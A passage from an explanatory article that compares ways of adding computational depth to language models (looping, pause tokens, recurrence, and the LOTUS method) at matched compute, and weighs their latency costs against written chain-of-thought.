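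This is the best result for pauses in any comparison at equal compute. The models had the same size and training text and used about the same amount of arithmetic, and the model with pauses had lower latency. But predicting ordinary text and answering general questions mostly doesn't require long chains of dependent steps. The result shows that width can help as much as depth on such tasks, so it doesn't contradict the ten-point gap on GSM8k.

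### Loops against layers and longer training

A 24-layer model that loops three times applies 72 layers to each token, as does a model with 72 separate layers. The two have equal depth and nearly equal compute, but the looped model stores only a third as many layers. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a looped model with an unlooped model of 3.9 billion parameters, matched in this way. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes a similar test, which compares a block of k layers run 24/k times with a full 24-layer model and with the same k layers run once. Looping saves parameters compared with the full model, and adds depth only compared with the k layers run once.

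Whether looping looks efficient therefore depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. In Zeng and colleagues' fitted curves, for example, a PonderLM model with 2.55 billion parameters matches a plain Pythia model with 6.9 billion. But the PonderLM model makes four passes, which is like using about 10 billion parameters once, so it needs more arithmetic per token than the Pythia model. *SMELT* (2026) proposes matching three things: total parameters, which limit how much a model can memorise; operations per token, which determine how much computation it needs; and the size of the KV cache, which limits the length of the text it can handle.

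Zeng and colleagues also matched training compute, with 70-million-parameter models. The plain model went through its text four times to use up the same budget, and PonderLM still had the lower loss. (Repeated text usually teaches a model less than new text, which may have favoured PonderLM.)

*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) measures data efficiency and compute efficiency separately by fitting two curves to unlooped models, one for the amount of training text and one for training compute. A looped model that needs 100 billion tokens to reach a score that the unlooped curve reaches at 150 billion has a data efficiency of 1.5. Looped models with a billion parameters reached a given score with less text than unlooped models, but they used more computation per token, so they did not necessarily need less compute overall.

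*Truncate or Not?* (2026) found that, at a fixed model size, small training budgets were best used on more text with no looping. With more compute, two loops became the best choice, and later four. According to the fitted formula, the best number of loops eventually grows as compute to the power of 0.24, and the best amount of text as compute to the power of 0.76. With ten times as much compute, the best choice would then be about 1.7 times as many loops and 5.8 times as much text. A two-loop model with 27% fewer parameters than the best unlooped model also reached a lower loss, using 8% more compute.

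Langford and colleagues' free pauses had shown almost no advantage over longer training when both used the same compute throughout. The two studies differ in models and budgets, so they don't show that loops are a better use of compute than pauses. But in both, training on more text is the baseline to outperform.

Depth can also build up from one token to the next. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) describes small language models that pass an internal state from each token to the next, as older recurrent networks did. With roughly equal compute per token, a recurrent model with two layers reached a validation loss of about 3.51, similar to the best ordinary Transformer, which had 16 layers. Both trained on about a billion tokens, very little by current standards. The recurrent models kept their state and recent context from one training sequence to the next, while the ordinary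 Transformers started each sequence without any, so the comparison doesn't isolate depth. Each state depends on the previous one, so the recurrent models can't process tokens in parallel during training.

### What the extra steps cost in waiting time

Every method that adds depth makes the user wait for the added steps. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports how Coconut's speed advantage over written reasoning shrinks as it uses more thoughts:

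| Continuous thoughts | Accuracy on GSM8k problems | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32.7% | 3.14× |
| 9 | 33.5% | 2.53× |
| 12 | 31.3% | 2.08× |
| 15 | 32.4% | 1.77× |
| 21 | 32.7% | 1.38× |

The figures fit a constant delay per thought, and everything else takes about as long as six thoughts. Accuracy didn't rise after the first six, although each further thought gave the model another full pass. Extra depth is evidently not enough. The model must also be trained to use it, and most GSM8k problems have only a few steps anyway.

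Looping delays every word a model generates. In *Closing the Loop*, an unlooped model with 1.4 billion parameters generates text about three times as fast as a looped model of the same size.

Pauses avoid most of this delay because, as London and Kanade note, a model can compute them in parallel. Even with three pauses after every generated word, the program can send the word and its pauses through the layers together, so the number of successive passes stays the same. This works best when the hardware has spare capacity. On a server already busy with many users, four times as much arithmetic will slow generation, and each cached pause takes up as much memory as a cached word.

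Token counts can hide this advantage. In the results for Abstract Chain-of-Thought, the pause model uses 142 tokens on MATH-500 and the full abstract method uses 144. But the pause model can process its 128 pauses in one pass, while the abstract method has to generate its abstract tokens one by one.

Adding pauses to the curriculum raised GPT-2's score on GSM8k by 2.5 points with almost no extra delay. A developer who needs quick answers could reasonably accept that gain and forgo the further ten points that a slower method would add.

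### Looping and padding trained together

The theorems suggest combining the two approaches, using padding for width and loops for depth. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, trained such a model, which they call LOTUS. They place a fixed number of blocks, each containing several blank positions, between the question and the answer. The model runs all the blocks through its layers together, adds the resulting vectors to the blanks' original embeddings, and repeats this several times.

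LOTUS also gives every blank position its own target, which the small 3SUM models lacked when they trained only on dots. In the pen example, the first block would have to predict "12 × 8 = 96" after the last loop, the second "96 + 5 = 101", and the third "101 × 2 = 202". The second block can get the 96 it needs from the first block between loops. The model answers directly from the vectors in the blocks, without writing these steps out, and a separate loss trains it to get the answer right.

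On Llama 3.2 3B, LOTUS came within one point of written CoT on GSM8k and did better on average on maths problems from outside its training set. Fan and colleagues report that earlier methods of this kind, including Coconut, fall further behind written reasoning as models grow beyond a billion parameters. When they varied the design, they found that both the looping and the step-by-step targets were essential, so padding alone wasn't enough even with good targets for every blank position.

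LOTUS's reasoning phase was 2.5 times as fast as written CoT when the written steps were short expressions, and 6.9 times as fast when they were full sentences. The speedup grows with wordier steps because written CoT takes one pass per token, while LOTUS always makes the same small number of passes.

The comparison doesn't control for compute. LOTUS has room for nearly every written step in the training data, and every position in its blocks goes through the layers several times, while written CoT processes each token once. So LOTUS probably does several times as much arithmetic for the same problem, but in far fewer successive steps.
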